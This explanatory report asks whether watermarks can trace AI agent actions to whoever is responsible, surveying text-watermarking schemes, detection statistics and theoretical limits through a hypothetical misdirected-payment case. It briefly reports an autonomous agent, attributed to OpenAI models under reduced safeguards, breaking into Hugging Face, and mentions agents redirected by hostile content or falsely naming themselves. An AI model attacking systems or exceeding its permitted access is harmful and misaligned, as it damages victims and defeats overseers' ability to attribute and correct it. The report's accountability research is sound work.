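# Can Watermarks Trace What AI Agents Do? The Limits of Watermarking for Accountability

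## What would it take to trace an agent's action to whoever is responsible?

In AI, a watermark is a pattern that a company places in a model's choices as the model generates output. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. Google built one into its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live responses and found no loss of quality. This kind of watermark helps people check content, such as when a teacher or editor wonders whether AI wrote an essay or article.

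An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that agents already make purchases, send emails and execute code. When an agent causes harm, investigators have to determine which system did it and under whose authority. Researchers disagree about how much a watermark can help with this.

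### From probabilities to payments

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal for marking text, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. The model assigns each of these tokens a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In a step called sampling, software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For example, if an email has reached "Thank you for your", the model might give "order" a probability of 50 per cent, "reply" 30 per cent and everything else the remaining 20. In a hundred runs, about fifty emails would continue with "order".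 A watermark lets the secret key influence the draw.

An agent puts this process in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with tokens that form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured command to other software, such as a request to read a file. The surrounding software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. The ordered record of tool calls, results and executed actions is the agent's trajectory. Codex's main product is often the changed code on the user's machine, and the closing message is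 only a notice of the change.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and separate code runs the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers wrote. For those, Anthropic receives the customer's description of the tool and whatever result the customer's code sends back, but never the code itself. So the company that supplies the model may see a request to pay an invoice and a line of text reporting success, but not the payment, while the bank sees the payment but none of the tokens that led to it.

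### Entropy, keys and detectors

Sampling leaves more room for a watermark when entropy is higher. Entropy measures, in bits, how much choice the model has among possible outputs. For options with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits because the result is nearly certain. Text contains both open choices and nearly certain ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", after which "Obama" follows almost automatically. A person and a model will write the same word there, and a watermark that forced a different one would spoil the sentence. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, which lowers the entropy.

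A key is the secret number that determines which choices the watermark favours. Without it, a watermarked output looks ordinary. A detector is the procedure that uses the key to score an output, then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the output carries the watermark.

Any detection threshold will produce some false positives, in which the detector flags text that the watermarked model did not produce. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed, a threshold of four standard deviations above the score expected by chance gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A company that used this threshold to screen a million unwatermarked emails would wrongly flag about thirty. If it lowered the threshold to two standard deviations to catch shorter texts, it would wrongly flag about 23,000. Whether thirty false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to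 the senders.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a small firm that makes garden furniture buys a purchasing agent from a reseller. The reseller built the agent on a hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers and answers requests over the internet. The reseller holds the account with the model company, but the agent's software runs on the firm's own office server. The firm's purchasing manager tells the agent to settle the month's timber invoices. The agent emails the supplier to confirm the amount, edits the script that turns invoices into payment instructions, and sends a payment through the bank's interface. The money goes to an account unrelated to the supplier.

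The model company and the reseller, which supplied the finished system, are both providers here. The firm is the operator, the party that runs the agent. The manager is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

Several explanations fit the facts. The model may have miscopied a digit. The edited script may have paired the supplier's name with the wrong row of a table. A fraudster may have answered the agent's email with new bank details. Or the manager may have typed the payment by hand and blamed the software. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these routes in general terms: an agent with a well-meaning operator can do harm because it misreads its goal, because someone configured it badly, or because content it came across redirected it. Each explanation could leave a different party bearing the loss, and no party has enough evidence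 to determine which is true.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The email | What wrote it, and on whose instructions |
| Bank | The payment request and the firm's credentials | The model, the session and the manager's request |
| Firm | The script, the agent's log, the manager's request | The model company's records |
| Reseller | The agent's configuration and its account with the model company | What ran on the firm's server, unless the firm shares it |
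| Model company | Prompts and tool calls, filed under the reseller's account | The email, the script and the payment as executed |

An investigator who wanted to get from the missing money to a responsible party would have to ask five questions.

1. Was an AI involved?
2. Which provider's model was it?
3. Which deployment or session of that model?
4. On whose authority did it act?
5. Is the record complete and unaltered?

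An investigator can be certain that an AI was involved in an attack without knowing whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous agent at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline within hours, but they could not tell which model had powered the attack. It might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had done it, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an evaluation for which the company had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

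OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity inside its evaluation, and Chocron and colleagues point out that attribution came only when the two investigations were connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. A watermark in the agent's commands might have shortened those five days, but only if OpenAI had put one there, it had survived, and someone with the key had agreed to check for it.

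An agent's own statement of its identity doesn't establish who is responsible for its actions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruder gives its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent" and asks whether the network's owner should conclude that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. The paper treats that inference as naive, and it is, because any software can give any name, and even a true name would identify the model's maker but not who set the agent its task.

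Finding the deployment or session mostly means searching the provider's logs. Those logs tie each model call to an account, but a provider serves many sessions at once, and an outside complaint contains nothing that identifies the right one. For the furniture firm, even a perfect search would return the reseller's account, and the reseller would then have to work out which customer's agent had made the call. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already trace actions by hand, using platform records, financial trails and legal process. They object that this can't keep up, because every incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations while agents produce incidents at machine speed. That objection is fair when there are many incidents, but the old methods might well be enough for one misdirected payment.

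Authority is harder to trace because no single message contains it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, would require every entry in an agent's record to state the chain of people and agents behind the action, which agent planned it, which one executed it, with what tool, and under what authority. The paper's reason is that "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user." The manager asked the agent to settle invoices. Whether that request covered rewriting the payment script depends on the manager's words and the firm's rules, and a technical trace can only preserve the evidence for deciding that.

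Chains of agents make this worse. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A began the task. Researchers have worked on proving who has permission to act, but tracing who caused an outcome through several delegations remains largely unsolved.

A record can appear to settle every other question and still be false, so whether it is complete and unaltered needs a separate check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda with a companion report on agents, makes the same distinction. It calls for identifiers that establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation", and lists auditability as a further principle, with tamper-evident logs of tool calls and their results.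 The furniture firm stands to lose money, and it keeps its agent's log on its own server. If someone there deletes the entry in which the manager approved the new bank details, every remaining entry may be genuine, but the log will still give a false account of what happened.

### Provenance, attribution and accountability

People often use "provenance", "attribution" and "accountability" interchangeably, which confuses the argument about watermarks. Provenance is where something came from. For example, the email to the timber supplier came from a certain company's model. Attribution means naming the source, but for agents, naming the model is seldom useful. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as using an observed interaction to find the operator responsible for deploying the agent. Accountability means that someone must answer for what happened by explaining it and, where necessary,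 bearing the consequences.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's plans for a national system of agent identities, defines accountability as requiring a reliable path from an agent's action to a definite legal person, with due process controlling who may follow it. An investigator must be able to verify the link from the action to the agent and the link from the agent to the person behind it independently. The study also warns that this person is not always the responsible one. A front company can register an agent and satisfy every check, yet have no connection with whoever gave the orders. A public reputation score does not solve this problem, because damage to the agent's reputation does not compensate the person the agent harmed.

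Accountability can also exist without provenance. A bank's contract can make the firm responsible for every payment sent with its credentials, whatever composed the request. Evidence about the model begins to matter only when the firm tries to pass the loss on to the reseller, or the reseller to the model company, and each party then has a motive to dispute that evidence.

### Why researchers proposed watermarks for agents

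*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, introduced the first watermark designed for an agent's behaviour. It addressed the risks that malicious agents could pose as real people on social media, for instance as a celebrity promoting a fake charity, and that competitors could copy a company's specialised agents. A text watermark would miss much of this, because an agent that repeatedly shares a misleading post does its damage by sharing it, whatever the wording. The watermarked text can also disappear when the model's output becomes an action. For example, a sentence about bookmarking a post and choosing a tag becomes only a bookmark and a tag. *Agent Guide* therefore places the watermark in the pattern of actions the agent chooses. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, added the needs of regulators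 and auditors as a motivation and hid a whole identifier in the agent's planning decisions, such as which tool to use next.

*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses the technical problem of verifying which agent produced an observed sequence of actions. It focuses mostly on ownership. A single high-quality trajectory for a software-engineering benchmark reportedly costs on the order of $100 to produce, and a rival can collect trajectories through ordinary paid access and train an imitation on them. The paper also cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8 per cent of which hid the model's reasoning and intermediate tokens, leaving an outside detector only the final actions to examine.

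Watermarks are better suited to protecting property than to assigning blame. A company that suspects a rival of copying its agent holds its own key, can collect as many of the rival's trajectories as it likes, and only needs to show a match. The furniture firm has just one email, one edited script and one payment, and somebody else holds the key. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026), among the newest of these proposals, describes watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". Signed records and agent identities handle authentication, which means proving who is making a request when it arrives.

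## How do text watermarks work, and what do "distortion-free" and "cryptographic" promise?

Most text watermarks change how software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, without changing the model itself. Dathathri and colleagues, whose SynthID-Text is the watermark in Gemini, divide such schemes into three parts. A seed generator turns the secret key and the last few tokens into numbers that look random. A sampling rule uses those numbers to choose the next token. Later, a scoring function recreates the numbers from the key and the finished text, and measures how closely the chosen tokens fit them. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt, so someone with the key could test the purchasing agent's email to the timber supplier without seeing the rest of the session.

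The schemes differ mainly in the sampling rule. Suppose the email so far reads "Thank you for your", and the model gives "order" a 90 per cent probability of coming next and "reply" 10 per cent.

### Green lists

For each new token, the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list, which gets a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list. The simplest version never picks a red token, so it would sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack". The main version adds a constant, δ (delta), to the raw score of every green token before the software converts scores into probabilities. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before, the software now picks the green one over the red one 88 per cent of the time, but a nearly certain word usually still appears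 even if it is red.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key will land on green by chance for about a share γ of their tokens. The detector's score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation that chance would produce. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, of which 90 are green. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The surplus of 40 gives a z of about 6.5, well above the usual threshold of four. An unwatermarked text of this length would contain that many green tokens less than once in a billion tries.

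Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they detected 98.4 per cent of the passages at a threshold of four. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, typically text the model had memorised.

The drawback is that the watermark distorts the model's probabilities. If the key makes "order" green and "reply" red, the chance of "order" rises from 90 to 98.5 per cent. If the lists are reversed, it falls to 55 per cent. If both cases are equally likely, the average is about 77 per cent, and "reply" turns up more than twice as often as it would without the watermark. *BiMark* (2025) keeps the green lists but uses coin flips to decide which tokens to favour, so the changes cancel out on average.

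### Aaronson's rule

An earlier proposal had already avoided the distortion. In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then spending a year at OpenAI, explained that a secret key could replace the random numbers that software uses to pick tokens.

*TextSeal* (2026), a newer scheme that builds on this one, gives the rule and its proof. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which makes r^(1/p) much smaller than r, so the software picks that token only if its r is very close to 1.

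In the email, "order" scores r^(1/0.9) and "reply" scores r^10. If "order" draws 0.5 and "reply" draws 0.90, the scores are 0.46 and 0.35, and "order" wins. If "reply" draws 0.95 instead, its score is 0.60 and it wins. In general, "order" wins whenever the r for "reply" is below the ninth root of its own r. Since the r for "reply" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is the ninth root itself. Averaging over all values of r for "order" gives

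∫₀¹ r^(1/9) dr = 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9

which is exactly the model's probability. The same result holds for a vocabulary of any size. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) considered other rules that score each token from its probability and its random number and pick the highest, and found that Aaronson's is essentially the only one with this property.

The detector recomputes r for each token. In ordinary text the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but watermarked text has more high ones. Aaronson's test adds up −ln(1 − r) over all tokens. The average per token is 1 for ordinary text, 1.5 where the model chose between two equally likely tokens, and about 1.26 for 90-to-10 choices like the one in the email. After 200 tokens with evenly balanced choices, the total would be about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the 200 expected for ordinary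 text. With 90-to-10 choices it would be about 251, or 3.6 standard deviations above.

Aaronson reported that OpenAI had a working prototype, built by the engineer Hendrik Kirchner, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. Later work has reduced the amount of text needed for detection. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, keeps Aaronson's sampling rule but replaces his test. Under the guarantee for the old test, halving the average entropy quadruples the length of text required. With the new test, it roughly doubles the length when one token is consistently much more likely than the others. Lattimore also proves that no detector without access to the model can do much better, if each token's probabilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) develops tests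 for text that arrives a piece at a time. A distortion-free scheme cannot watermark text where the model had no choice of tokens, so neither paper's tests can detect a watermark there.

### Tournament sampling

Google's scheme runs a knockout competition among possible next tokens. In a small example from Dathathri and colleagues, software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, often with repeats, and pairs them at random. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. The higher score in each pair goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The candidate left after three rounds becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores that the tokens in a text would have received in every round. This average is close to 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

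The email example shows why this doesn't change the odds. In a single pair, both candidates are "order" 81 per cent of the time and both are "reply" 1 per cent of the time. The other 18 per cent of pairs contain one of each, and across all keys each word wins half of those matches. So "order" wins 81 + 9 = 90 per cent of the time. This balance depends on having exactly two competitors in each match. With three, "order" would win about 88 per cent of the time. Google offers that kind of setting as a "distortionary" version, which gives a stronger watermark but somewhat lower text quality.

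Each round adds evidence but leaves less choice for later rounds, so they add less. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. A literal 30-round tournament would need more than a billion candidates per token, but a faster version of the calculation avoids drawing them. On Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model, the watermark raised the time per token by 0.57 per cent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. At equal text length, the watermark was easier to detect than Aaronson's, especially when entropy was low.

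In the live test, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and the same number to an unwatermarked one. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

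This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make chat responses worse, but weaker evidence for other uses. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point out that any experiment can miss a class of prompts on which the watermark does harm. Users also rate one response at a time, so their ratings are unlikely to reveal a change that is visible only across many responses.

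### Unchanged on average

Aaronson's rule and two-way tournaments preserve the model's word probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. But a company uses one key for a long time, so those probabilities can shift when the same words come up again.

Suppose the purchasing agent writes a hundred emails that each reach "Thank you for your", with the same 90-to-10 odds that the next word is "order" rather than "reply". Without a watermark, about ninety continue with "order". Under Aaronson's rule, the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same values of r, so all hundred emails continue with the same word, whether "order" or "reply". *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the same prompt always yields the same response. It proposes adding another random draw after the keyed one, which restores variety, but the scheme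 then no longer reproduces the model's probabilities exactly.

Repetition within a single response can also trap the text in a loop, because each time a phrase recurs, the watermark pushes the next word the same way. Dathathri and colleagues avoid this by switching the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already served as a seed. Detectors must also correct for repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human writer who uses the name twenty times will seem to favour green tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues count the pair only once. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives this practice a mathematical basis for several schemes, including Aaronson's.

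Researchers have used "distortion-free" and similar terms for several different promises. The main ones, from weakest to strongest, are these.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged single token | Averaged over keys, each next token keeps its probability | A phrase that recurs can get the same push each time |
| Unchanged single output | Averaged over keys, each whole response keeps its probability | Separate responses may resemble one another |
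| Undetectable | Without the key, no efficient test can tell watermarked output from ordinary output, even over many queries | Responses with little entropy carry no watermark, and the proof depends on unproven assumptions |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two with an image generator whose watermark makes it produce only pictures of dogs. If the pictures are excellent, the problem can't be detected from any single one.

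Google runs SynthID-Text at the middle level. The software could extend the guarantee to K responses by remembering the seeds from the last K responses and switching the watermark off whenever one recurred. But it would have to store and search more history, and it would watermark fewer tokens. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their setting makes responses somewhat less varied, though it reduces variety less than Aaronson's rule does at the same detection rate. The loss may not matter for invoice emails, but it could matter to an operator who runs an agent ten times on a hard problem and keeps the best attempt, because that only helps if the attempts differ.

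### Undetectable watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, require more than an unchanged average. In their definition, a tester has access to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The tester may send any prompts to both, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially in the security parameter λ (lambda), which is the key length in bits in their scheme. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ.

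This guarantee covers quality as well as secrecy, because if the watermark made responses worse by any measure a computer could calculate efficiently, the tester could use that measure to detect it. No finite set of experiments can provide the same guarantee.

The method works on bits, so the software first converts each token to a string of zeros and ones, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary.

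1. It generates the start of the response with ordinary random numbers, until the choices made so far have used up λ bits of entropy.
2. It treats that opening as a serial number for the response. A cryptographic function combines the opening with the key and the position of each later bit to produce a number u between 0 and 1.
3. It writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.
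4. To check a text, the detector tries every possible opening and tests whether the remaining bits fit the numbers that the opening would have produced.

With λ at 128, two responses will practically never share an opening, so the numbers practically never repeat. This fixes the problem of the hundred identical emails if the agent has enough freedom in how it starts each one, because the choices after "Thank you for your" will then vary normally. Any function that meets a standard cryptographic requirement will work.

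Christ and colleagues also prove that text written without the key has only a negligible chance of setting off the detector, whoever wrote it. They consider this essential because false accusations against students had already made the news.

Detection requires enough entropy. A response that never reaches λ bits of entropy carries no watermark, which could include many short emails. Watermarks are hard to detect even in long responses, because the published detector raises an alarm only if the score exceeds its expected value by λ√L, where L is the text's length in bits. If λ is 128 and the model has one bit of entropy per 17-bit token, that formula requires a text of more than half a million tokens. A practical detector could set a much lower threshold, but that would weaken the false-positive guarantee. The proof shows that undetectable watermarks are possible, but a company could not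 use this detector as it stands.

### Pseudorandom codes

Changing a single word in the opening alters the serial number and disrupts everything that depends on it. A scheme could use a short window of recent text instead, so that each edit does less damage, but short windows soon repeat. According to *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024), with a window of ℓ random bits, repeats and visible correlations appear after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) samples. For a 40-bit window, that is about a million samples.

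Their solution adapts error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. The redundancy normally creates a pattern that anyone can find. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the decoding key can find the pattern, and the bits look random to everyone else.

The decoding key is a list of small groups of positions. In an undamaged codeword, the bits in each group add up to an even number, while in a random string this happens in about half of the groups. Christ and Gunn deliberately add some noise to every codeword, but clearly more than half of the groups still have even sums, so the decoder can recognize a codeword by counting them. Finding the groups without the key appears to be very hard. This rests mainly on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which is that the outputs of a random linear formula over bits,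 with a few of them flipped, look random to any efficient algorithm.

To watermark text, software draws a new codeword for each response and uses it in place of the random bits that would normally determine the model's choices. Each bit of the text is therefore more likely to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of the codeword and decodes it. Because the codeword changes each time, anyone without the key sees no common pattern across responses. The code tolerates a fixed share of random substitutions and deletions, but a person rewriting an email does not change words at random.

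"Cryptographic" therefore promises security only as long as the assumptions hold. A reviewer of Christ and Gunn's paper noticed that newer work had disproved one of their assumptions at the settings they had chosen. They also found a gap in their proof that long responses would be detectable. They repaired both, and their results survived. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust to errors, not only Christ and Gunn's, implies a pseudorandom code. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites constructions that depend on a strong form of LPN.

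Practical schemes and provably undetectable ones are still mostly separate. An earlier distortion-free method, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, used a fixed list of random numbers as its key. Each response on its own had the right probabilities, but every response used the same numbers at the same positions, so certain words could become unusually common as the first word. Using many lists would help but would slow detection. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) offers a faster alternative with far more varied responses, tested on two small models, LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. The paper also gives a version with a proof of undetectability, but that version is a theoretical construction.

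### Watermarks that anyone can check

All of these detectors use a secret key. If the timber supplier wanted to know whether a company's model wrote the email, it would have to ask that company or someone the company trusted with the key. Christ and colleagues note that a company could publish its key without making the text any worse, but then anyone could use the key to write text that carried the watermark.

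*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can make. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the signed text changes. The model writes a stretch of text normally, then software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs the hash. The software adds some redundancy to the signature and hides the result, bit by bit, in the text that follows. To hide a bit, it looks for a next block of tokens whose hash gives the right value. Anyone with the public key can extract the signature and check it against the first stretch of text. Only people who have the public key can tell that the text is watermarked.

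A common type of signature is 512 bits long. If each bit took a block of eight tokens, the signature would take about 4,000 tokens, or several pages of text, before any redundancy. The model must also have enough freedom in each block to find wording that encodes the right bit. The scheme could suit a long report, but probably not the supplier's email.

A watermark that survives edits is also weaker proof of authorship. If a detector still recognises a text after small changes, someone can make a harmless response harmful with a few edits and have the detector attribute it to the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest using two tests on the same watermark, a tolerant one for finding AI text and a strict one for assigning it to a source. Christ and Gunn had already designed such a scheme, with a secret detector that tolerates errors and a public procedure that accepts only what the model actually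 wrote. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) continues this line of work, requiring undetectability and giving the checker a separate verification key.

### Settings, edits and people

The three guarantees compare watermarked text with unwatermarked text from the same model under the same settings, and whoever runs an agent can often change those settings. Temperature makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones that together reach a chosen total probability. Dathathri and colleagues apply their watermark after these adjustments, so the guarantee at a low temperature is only that the text matches unwatermarked text at that temperature. If the software always takes the most likely token, the watermark cannot influence the choice.

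The effect of settings can also depend on how a company has built its watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. It gives no such warning for the newer models it covers. The reseller that built the furniture firm's agent would probably have chosen these settings, and the firm might not know what they were.

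Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this protection a watermark needs. Christ and Gunn concede that visible changes might be acceptable if the text stayed good, but they insist on undetectability because, they argue, nobody can measure quality in every use of a model. Google accepted a weaker guarantee in return for easier detection and less computation, then checked the result in its live test of Gemini. That tradeoff seems sensible for a chatbot, but it is harder to know which measurements would be enough for an agent whose output goes into other software.

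The three guarantees concern quality and secrecy, and none of them covers what happens when someone edits the text. A watermark could meet the definition of undetectability and still disappear when a person reworded the opening of an email. Survival under editing needs its own proof or experiment, as does the error tolerance of pseudorandom codes.

The guarantees also don't mean that a watermark identifies anyone. The basic schemes are zero-bit, so the detector reports only whether the watermark is present. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat. A multi-bit watermark could carry more information. Zamir's *Excuse me, sir?* (2024) extends the undetectable scheme so that a response can hide any message, which only a key holder can read. The message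 could be an account number, though for the misdirected payment it would again lead only to the reseller. Because the message is undetectable, neither the reseller nor the firm could tell from the agent's emails whether they contained one.

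## Is there room for a watermark in an action?

The purchasing agent could word its email to the timber supplier in thousands of ways, but it has very few ways to pay an invoice. The account number and the amount must be right, and the bank's interface determines nearly everything else. That leaves little room for a text watermark. Researchers have calculated how little, and their result applies to every possible distortion-free scheme.

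### The limit on detection

P(x) is the probability that the model produces a particular output x, such as a payment call written out in full. Let α (alpha) be the highest false-positive rate that an investigator will accept on any fixed output. If someone without the key happens to write x, the detector may flag it under at most a fraction α of all possible keys.

Now consider the chance that the watermarked model produces x and the detector also flags it. This chance can't exceed P(x), because a distortion-free watermark leaves the model producing x with probability P(x), flagged or not. It also can't exceed α, because the detector flags x under at most that share of the keys, whoever wrote it. Adding up the smaller of the two numbers over all possible outputs gives a ceiling on the detection power, which is the chance that the detector catches a watermarked output:

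power ≤ Σ min(P(x), α)

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, expressed this limit as a minimum miss rate. A distortion-free watermark's miss rate can't be lower than the sum of P(x) − α over all outputs whose probability exceeds α. They also describe a scheme that reaches the limit, although its detector has to know the model and the prompt. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, proved that the limit holds for any embedding method, any detector and any design for the shared random numbers.

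One of the schemes that He and colleagues constructed shows why a watermark is hard to detect when one output is nearly certain. Suppose the key selects a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each output is assigned a stretch of the line as long as its probability, up to a maximum of α. If the point lands in an output's stretch, the model produces that output, and the detector later confirms that the two match. If the point lands on the unassigned part of the line, the software picks one of the outputs whose probability exceeded α, and the detector always reports no watermark. Most of a nearly certain output's probability therefore lies in the part of the line where detection is impossible.

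### One payment call

Suppose the model writes the payment call in a standard form 95 per cent of the time and otherwise uses one of fifty variants, each with a probability of 0.001. A variant might list the fields in a different order or write the amount as 1200.00 instead of 1200. If the investigator accepts a false-positive rate of 0.001, the standard form adds only 0.001 to the power of the best possible detector, the same as each variant. The total is 0.051, so that detector would catch about 5 per cent of the agent's payment calls.

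At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the total is 51 × 0.000001, or about 0.005 per cent, so the detector would catch roughly one call in 20,000. The looser rate might suit a single inquiry, but not a bank that screens millions of payments.

Accepting some distortion, the usual remedy, doesn't help here. Huang and colleagues show that each percentage point of distortion can lower the miss rate by up to one percentage point when there are enough possible outputs. But this call has only 51 acceptable forms, and each can add at most α to the power, however often the watermark makes the model use it. The power therefore stays at or below 51α unless the model starts producing malformed or wrong calls.

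If a watermark interferes with numbers, there is a real risk of wrong calls. *SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?* (2025), a different survey from the one by Zhao and colleagues, compared a model's ordinary output with watermarked versions. A 0.7 per cent drop in the Nasdaq index became a drop of 0.6, 1.2 or 1.4 per cent, depending on the watermark, and an economic growth rate of 2.5 per cent became 1 or 3.5 per cent. Some of this may be chance, but a distorting watermark can make wrong figures more common, and a wrong figure in a payment call could send the wrong amount of money.

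He and colleagues require a low false-positive rate on every output, including ones that people rarely write, because human text can have any structure. The limit would be less strict if the detector only had to be right about typical human writing, since it could then flag unusual forms more freely. For payments, however, the strict requirement is also realistic. A person or an ordinary accounting program paying the same invoice through the same interface would probably send the standard form too, so the detector must avoid falsely flagging that form.

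### Twenty free choices

The limit also shows how much freedom a watermark would need. Here, a choice is free if it has two equally likely and equally good options, whatever the model chose before. Ten free choices give 1,024 equally likely outputs, and twenty give 1,048,576. The table shows the highest possible detection power.

| Free yes-or-no choices | Possible outputs | At one false positive in 1,000 | At one in a million |
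|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 100% | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 100% | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |

The key can determine all twenty free choices, and the detector checks whether they all match. Someone without the key would match all twenty by luck about once in a million tries. Twenty is the minimum and leaves no margin for damage. If the detector had to tolerate three mismatches, the chance of a false positive would rise to about one in 800.

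A single action rarely offers twenty such choices, but a long trajectory might, because the freedom in separate steps adds up. If the agent makes independent payment calls like the one above, then at a false positive rate of one in a million, the limit on power rises from 0.005 per cent for one call to about 72 per cent for fifty calls and 95 per cent for about ninety.

For longer outputs, Huang and colleagues worked out how the required length grows if each token is independent and equally uncertain. It is proportional to

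(ln(1/h) / h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

where h is the average entropy per token, in units of about 1.44 bits, and β (beta) is the acceptable miss rate. Cutting h from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the required length about twenty times greater. A stricter false-positive rate costs much less. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, moving from one false positive in a thousand to one in a million adds only about 70 per cent to the length, whereas for the single payment call it cut the power a thousandfold.

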